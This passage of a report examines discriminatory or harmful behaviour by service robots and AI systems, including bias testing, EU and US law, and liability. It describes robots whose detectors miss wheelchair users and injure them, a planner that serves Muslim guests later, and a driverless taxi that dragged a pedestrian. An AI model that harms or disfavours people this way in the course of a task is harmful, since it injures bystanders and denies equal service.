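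A better rule for waits and detection rates would set the largest acceptable gap between groups in advance and pass the robot only if the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. Under this rule, a smaller test would be harder to pass. If the limit is five percentage points and the robot succeeds 90% of the time with both groups, the test needs about 760 trials per group to give the robot an 80% chance of passing. The limit should depend on the potential harm, since a five-point gap might be tolerable in how often a robot delivers luggage promptly but not in how often it stops at a crossing.

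The strict standard is more reasonable when the tester changes only a racial or religious label in the planner's input. The label is irrelevant to carrying luggage, so even a small consistent effect needs an explanation. The standard should have exceptions for disability, because a robot can have a good reason to treat a disabled guest differently, such as giving a guest who stammers more time to answer.

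### What standards and law require

The international safety standard for service robots is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and a replacement with a wider scope reached its final draft in 2026. The summary in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes hazards and physical contact with people, but does not mention discrimination or results broken down by group. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying passengers, so it would not specify how to test a driverless taxi.

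Two other documents deal more directly with ethics and bias. BS 8611 is a British guide to identifying and reducing the ethical hazards of robots. Under IEEE 7003, an engineering standard on algorithmic bias, developers are expected to identify the people a system affects, consider whether its data represent them, and document this in a "bias profile". Developers have to follow either one only if a contract or regulator requires it.

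The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car could meet this benchmark on average and still stop later for children than for adults. To reveal the difference, the principles would need to require separate results for children and adults, but the Act does not oblige the government to include such a requirement.

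The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general requirement to report test results by group. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also state in the technical documentation how accurate the system is for the specific groups they intend it to be used on. That wording may not cover bystanders near a delivery robot, since the robot is not intended to be used on them.

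Many service robots will fall outside these duties. Under amendments in force since 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), software counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes software meant solely for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience, but such software can still qualify if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A hotel robot's collision detector could therefore be high-risk. A planner that only decides whose bags to take first is the part most likely to pass over a guest because of religion, but it would normally not be high-risk because a wrong choice injures nobody.

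The amendments also postponed the main duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as inferring age from a face | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes substantially afterwards. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick.

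Robots are usually machinery, which the amendments moved to the part of the AI Act that already covered motor vehicles. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to products in that part. Instead, the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements into machinery law so that they apply from 2 August 2028 (SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*). Whether robot makers must report accuracy by group will therefore depend on how closely the new machinery rules follow the AI Act.

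In the US, no federal law appears to require a robot company to test for discrimination before deployment or to publish results by group.

### Access, software updates and trait data

Anyone who can book a room or a ride can run a paired test without the operator's help. Testing the planner requires the exact model and the wording of its prompts, which the manufacturer normally keeps confidential, and a researcher who guesses the prompts is testing a different system. Hotels have more leverage than researchers because they can refuse to hire a robot unless the manufacturer supplies a test copy and access to its logs.

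Software updates can quickly make a result out of date. At ten joint visits a day, the 194 visits needed to detect a 60% preference take almost three weeks, and the manufacturer may update the robot during that time. Each visit is still a fair comparison because both guests meet the same version. But the overall result would average two versions and might not be accurate for either, so testers should record the version at every visit. The manufacturer can rerun the planner and simulation tests before each update, and repeat the live test after major changes.

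Analysing logs by group requires information about customers' traits, which privacy law restricts. EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion and health, including disability, but not to data on sex or age. The 2026 amendments allow operators, and developers of systems that are not high-risk, to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary, a limit that EU data protection authorities had recommended in January, according to the National Law Review. Operators and developers must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough. If they use the protected data, they must restrict access to it and delete it on time. Orrick points out that the amendment does not require anyone to do this work.

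Hundt and colleagues oppose using software to guess people's race from video, even when the guess is correct, and distinguish this from using traits that people have reported about themselves. Paired tests largely avoid the need to guess because the participants volunteer and can describe their own traits. A hotel can use such tests to check for discrimination by religion without recording any guest's religion.

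## Liability after a discriminatory act

Suppose a customer orders a restaurant meal through a delivery app. A robot is carrying the meal along a pavement in Los Angeles when a woman in a wheelchair comes towards it. The robot's detector gives her a confidence score below the threshold, so the robot does not slow down. It hits her footrest and breaks her ankle. One company operates the robot, a second built it and a third supplied the detection model.

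The woman can claim under injury law, civil rights law or both. Her injury claim is probably stronger, because it doesn't require her to prove that the robot would have detected a person on foot.

### Five possible defendants

| Defendant | Main claim for the injury | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Negligence | It ran the robot without reasonable care |
| Restaurant | Negligence | It was careless itself, or controlled the operator's work |
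| Delivery platform | Negligence | It controlled where or how the robot travelled |
| Manufacturer | Product liability | The robot's design, construction or warnings were defective |
| Model developer | Product liability or negligence | The detector was defective, or its developer was careless |

The operator is the most obvious defendant. It should expect its robots to meet wheelchair users, and it must take reasonable care towards them. The House of Lords applied this principle in *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), in which a blind man tripped over a hammer that workmen had left across a pavement to guard a trench. Sighted people could see the hammer, but the company should have foreseen that blind people would use the pavement too. If a robot operator's own tests showed that its detector often missed wheelchairs and it deployed the robot anyway, the results would be strong evidence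 of negligence. An operator that did no tests could also be found negligent, because a court could decide that a careful operator would have done them.

The restaurant is normally not responsible for an independent delivery company's carelessness, but it might be if its staff sent out a robot they knew was faulty. The platform's liability depends on how much it controls, which was also the main issue when Judge Kim let the government's case against Uber proceed. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot hit him plans to sue Uber as well as an autonomous vehicle company.

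A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, and in California bystanders can claim as well as buyers. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. It would have to explain, for example, why it did not add a second sensor at wheelchair height. A product liability claim is less certain when one company builds and operates its own robots, as Starship does, because this area of law developed for businesses that sell or hire out goods. An injured person could still sue such a company for negligence.

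The model developer is the hardest to hold liable. US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, although a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A supplier of a sound, general-purpose component is also usually not liable for how another company builds it into a machine. The developer would be more likely to be liable if it had tuned the detector for this robot and chosen the threshold.

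Contracts between these companies often include an indemnity, a promise by one to cover another's losses. An indemnity does not limit whom the woman can sue, but it can determine who finally pays. Courts disagree about indemnities for disability discrimination. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the Fourth Circuit refused to let a property company pass its whole liability to its architect, because the company would then have little reason to comply with the law. In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM* (2017), a case about a bus facility, the Ninth Circuit let the city seek indemnity from its contractors. A hotel may therefore be unable to use the robot manufacturer's indemnity to cover a civil rights claim.

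### The Arizona injury suit

In autumn 2023, a Starship robot knocked down Trudy Perez, 73, who was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University. She alleges in her lawsuit that the robot crossed in front of her and then reversed into her as she walked behind it, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The university police reported that the robot drove away and then reversed again.

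The officer recorded a cut on Perez's arm. Her lawyers say she also had a spinal fracture and has a lifelong impairment, so the extent of her injuries may be in dispute. Starship gave the robot's video to the police, which should help establish how the robot moved. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer, told KYMA that Arizona requires a person to monitor each delivery robot remotely and the company to carry at least $100,000 of insurance per robot.

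Perez alleges that Starship failed to operate the robot safely. She does not need to compare her treatment with anyone else's, and a court could award her damages without considering whether the robot detects older people less reliably. That makes the case easier to bring, but a company could lose such a suit without learning that its robots injure one group more than another.

### Remedies under civil rights law

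The remedies for discrimination vary much more than the wording of the prohibitions does.

| Law | What a private claimant can get | What the government can get |
|---|---|---|
| Title II of the Civil Rights Act | Injunction and lawyers' fees | Injunction |
| Title III of the ADA | Injunction and lawyers' fees | Injunction, damages for victims and civil penalties |
| Section 1981 | Damages, sometimes including punitive damages, and injunction | No separate government remedy |
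| California's Unruh Act | Up to three times actual damages, with a minimum of $4,000 per offence, plus lawyers' fees | Injunction, sought by state or local officials |

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. To get one, a claimant generally has to show a real risk of future harm, a rule the Supreme Court applied strictly in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). If a hotel robot ignored a tourist once, the tourist may not be able to show that they will meet it again. The hotel could also end the case by permanently withdrawing the robot.

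Section 1981 allows damages without a fixed cap, but only for intentional race discrimination. The ADA originally set civil penalties at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, and the government has since raised both limits for inflation. Damages for victims can be much larger than these penalties, and the government is seeking such damages from Uber and Lyft.

The woman with the broken ankle was not using the delivery service, so neither Title III of the ADA nor the Unruh Act fits her case well. California's Disabled Persons Act, which protects the right to use pavements, allows damages of up to three times the actual loss, with a minimum of $1,000. A court would have to decide whether one accidental collision interferes with that right. If she had been the customer collecting the meal, she could have added claims under the other two laws.

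Whether victims of discrimination receive any money can depend on where they live, even when they suffered the same discrimination. The Law Office of Lainey Feingold (2025) describes a settlement over the website of the clothing retailer Fashion Nova, which blind customers said they could not use with screen-reading software. The settlement created a $5.15 million fund, part of it for legal and administrative costs. Blind customers in California could receive payments, but those in the other 49 states received nothing.

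### Blind patients and check-in kiosks

The closest precedent for a service robot that excludes disabled customers is a case about touchscreen check-in kiosks. Labcorp, a company that runs blood and urine tests, introduced the kiosks in 2016 and cut staff at its patient centres. Public Citizen's *LabCorp v. Davis* says that the company could have had a kiosk accessible to blind patients but chose one that was not. Luke Davis, Julian Vargas and the American Council of the Blind sued. Vargas had to wait for an employee to notice him before he could check in.

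The trial court certified two classes, meaning groups whose claims it would decide together. One consists of blind patients in California who seek damages under the Unruh Act, and the other of blind patients nationwide who seek an injunction under the ADA and two other federal laws. The Ninth Circuit (2024) upheld both classes. Labcorp objected that some members might not have suffered any "difficulty, discomfort, or embarrassment", but according to Launey and Jenkins, lawyers at the firm Seyfarth, the court held that only claims about the construction of buildings require this.

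In an accessibility suit against Labcorp, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a damages class can include uninjured people, but dismissed the case on 5 June 2025 without answering (Arnold & Porter, *Supreme Court Sidesteps Key Class Certification Questions in Accessibility Suit*, 2025). Justice Kavanaugh dissented, noting that the damages sought could reach about $500 million a year. In March 2026 each side asked the trial court to rule in its favour without a trial. Labcorp reported no decision on those requests in its filing for the quarter ending on 30 June, and said it would defend the case vigorously.

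Vargas also sued Quest Diagnostics, a competitor with similar kiosks, and that case went to trial. Quest had added audio instructions and a three-finger swipe for blind patients, and argued that this ended the dispute. But an expert who visited 24 centres with the new feature found technical problems at every one. In *Vargas v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical Laboratories, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld an order requiring a "reliable method of quickly and easily summoning" a member of staff. The order did not require Quest to replace its kiosks. The trial judge planned to monitor compliance for two years, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Vargas v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical Laboratories, Inc*.

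The court based that nationwide order on evidence from six patients who had visited seven centres, complaints from 29 people, and proof of how the kiosks worked. The claimants did not need a large statistical study. A hotel chain whose luggage robots respond only to speech could face a similar order if a few deaf guests testified.

Vargas received $4,000 in damages, but the trial judge refused to certify a damages class because some blind patients might have checked in easily with help from staff or a companion. The appeals court found the refusal reasonable, although it had allowed a damages class against Labcorp a year earlier. In both cases it gave the trial judge considerable discretion, and neither ruling is binding precedent.

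A speech-only robot resembles the Labcorp kiosk because no deaf guest can hear its questions. By contrast, a detector that sometimes misses some wheelchair users injures or delays only a few of them, and each would probably have to prove what happened to them. Staff help may also be a weaker defence than it appears. In the Quest case, the Justice Department argued that such help was inadequate if blind patients with appointments ended up behind people without them, according to the blog that Launey and Jenkins write for.

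### Mobley v. Workday and vendors as agents

A hotel may have little idea why its robot treats one guest better than another, while the company that supplied the robot's planning software may know how to correct it. A current employment case tests whether people who were discriminated against by a software vendor's customer can sue the vendor directly.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let his disparate impact claims continue. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that employers had made Workday their agent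 by delegating the job of rejecting applicants to it (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying each employer's criteria mechanically.

One objection is that an agent must be under its principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's model or supervise it as it runs. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. Employers can turn off features, override rejections or end the contract. Hotels have similar powers over a hired robot.

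Judge Lin ruled again on 22 June 2026, when the case was still at an early stage on the merits. She held that under California employment law, Workday's liability as an agent depends on its own conduct, not its customers' liability, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates.

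The argument is harder to apply to hotels and restaurants. Federal employment statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, but Title III of the ADA applies to whoever owns, leases or operates a public accommodation and has no similar definition. California's Unruh Act may be more useful to claimants, because its damages provision covers anyone who "aids" a denial of equal service. But they would generally have to prove intent unless they rely on an ADA violation.

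If courts extended *Mobley* to services, the company behind a planner that ranks guests would be much more exposed to liability than the maker of the robot's lidar. The ruling would add little to the wheelchair user's injury claim, because a detector that fails to register her has not taken over deciding whether to serve her. Disputes over indemnities could also increase, a risk that Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* identifies for employers and vendors.

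### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

If the collision happened in the EU, the woman would soon have a clearer claim against the model developer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

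The woman could claim against the robot's manufacturer and the maker of a defective component, such as the detector, without proving that either was careless. She could recover for her ankle, for medically recognised psychological harm and for damage to her wheelchair. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by software updates they control. The delivery app would usually fall outside the directive because it arranged a delivery and did not sell the robot.

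The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

These advantages apply only to the types of damage that the directive covers. Under recital 24, discrimination, privacy infringement and purely economic loss "should not by themselves trigger liability". A guest who waits six minutes because the planner disfavours Muslims therefore has no claim under the directive, but can still use anti-discrimination law, which the recital leaves intact. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove,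 but withdrew it in 2025.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December, so they do not cover an earlier crash in Estonia. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a bus carrying passengers collided with a delivery robot there in November 2026, injuring nine people.

European discrimination law can give the guest more than US federal law does. In *Braathens* (2021), an airline singled out a passenger for an extra security check, allegedly because of his ethnic origin. It agreed to compensate him but denied discriminating. The EU Court of Justice held that he was entitled to have a court decide whether discrimination had occurred. In the UK, the Equality Act allows compensation for injury to feelings, so a guest who was passed over could recover money even without a financial loss.

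### When prevention costs less than liability

A business that considers only money will prevent a discriminatory act if

C < d × s × A

where C is the cost of preventing it, d is the chance that someone detects it, s is the chance that a claim then succeeds, and A is the award. The numbers below are invented.

| | Wheelchair user injured | Guest served late |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 90% | 2% |
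| Chance of a successful claim | 50% | 10% |
| Award | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected liability per incident | $90,000 | $8 |

A $50,000 improvement to the detector would pay for itself within a year if it prevented one such injury in that time, but spending the same amount on the planner to prevent 1,000 discriminatory delays would save only $8,000.

All three factors favour injury claims over discrimination claims. A person with a broken ankle knows what happened, while a guest who waits six minutes for a robot may assume that it was busy. An injury claim does not require a comparison with other people or proof of intent, and medical costs increase the award. A private claim under Title II or the ADA brings no damages.

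Lawyers' fees and class actions can raise the expected liability. Vargas received $4,000 in the Quest case, but his side asked for more than $10 million in fees. For class actions, suppose there is a 20% chance that someone discovers the pattern behind the 1,000 delays, and a 25% chance that a class action then wins $4,000 for each guest. The expected liability is $200,000, four times the cost of improving the planner, which is why the dispute over damages classes in the kiosk cases matters so much.

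The precautions that injury claims encourage may not prevent other discrimination. For example, the cheapest way to avoid collisions may be to make robots stop whenever they are uncertain, which could leave more of them blocking kerb ramps. Injury awards can also be lower for some groups, because compensation for lost earnings depends partly on what the victim would have earned. The same fracture may cost an operator less if the victim is retired or out of work. California bars courts from reducing these awards because of race, ethnicity or gender, but that rule does not mention age or disability.

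Public anger could give a company another reason to prevent discrimination, but Bigman and colleagues found that people are less angry when software is responsible. Participants in their eight studies, who included tech workers and members of the public, read about sex discrimination in hiring by either a person or an algorithm. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

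If jurors react the same way, both s and A will be lower for discrimination by robots. But the studies were about hiring, not a machine that hurts someone in public. They are also less relevant to private ADA claims, because judges, not juries, decide whether to grant injunctions.

### Operating permits

A regulator that issues operating permits can set conditions before a robot enters service, without waiting for an injured person to sue. It can require a company to keep its robots away from kerb ramps, report failures by demographic group or provide accessible vehicles. These conditions can protect bystanders, whom public accommodations law mostly does not cover.

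A regulator can also act much faster than a court. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. A separate state regulator later fined Cruise $112,500, a small sum compared with the revenue a large fleet loses while it is off the road.

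That case concerned safety, and a regulator may be less willing to suspend a fleet because it serves one group more slowly. Permits also depend on what the regulator chooses to require and enforce. Kelsey Brickl could not get Nevada's regulator to reconsider Waymo's approval. A permit system would protect people like her better if they could file complaints that the regulator had to answer. The woman with the broken ankle would still need her injury claim to get compensation.
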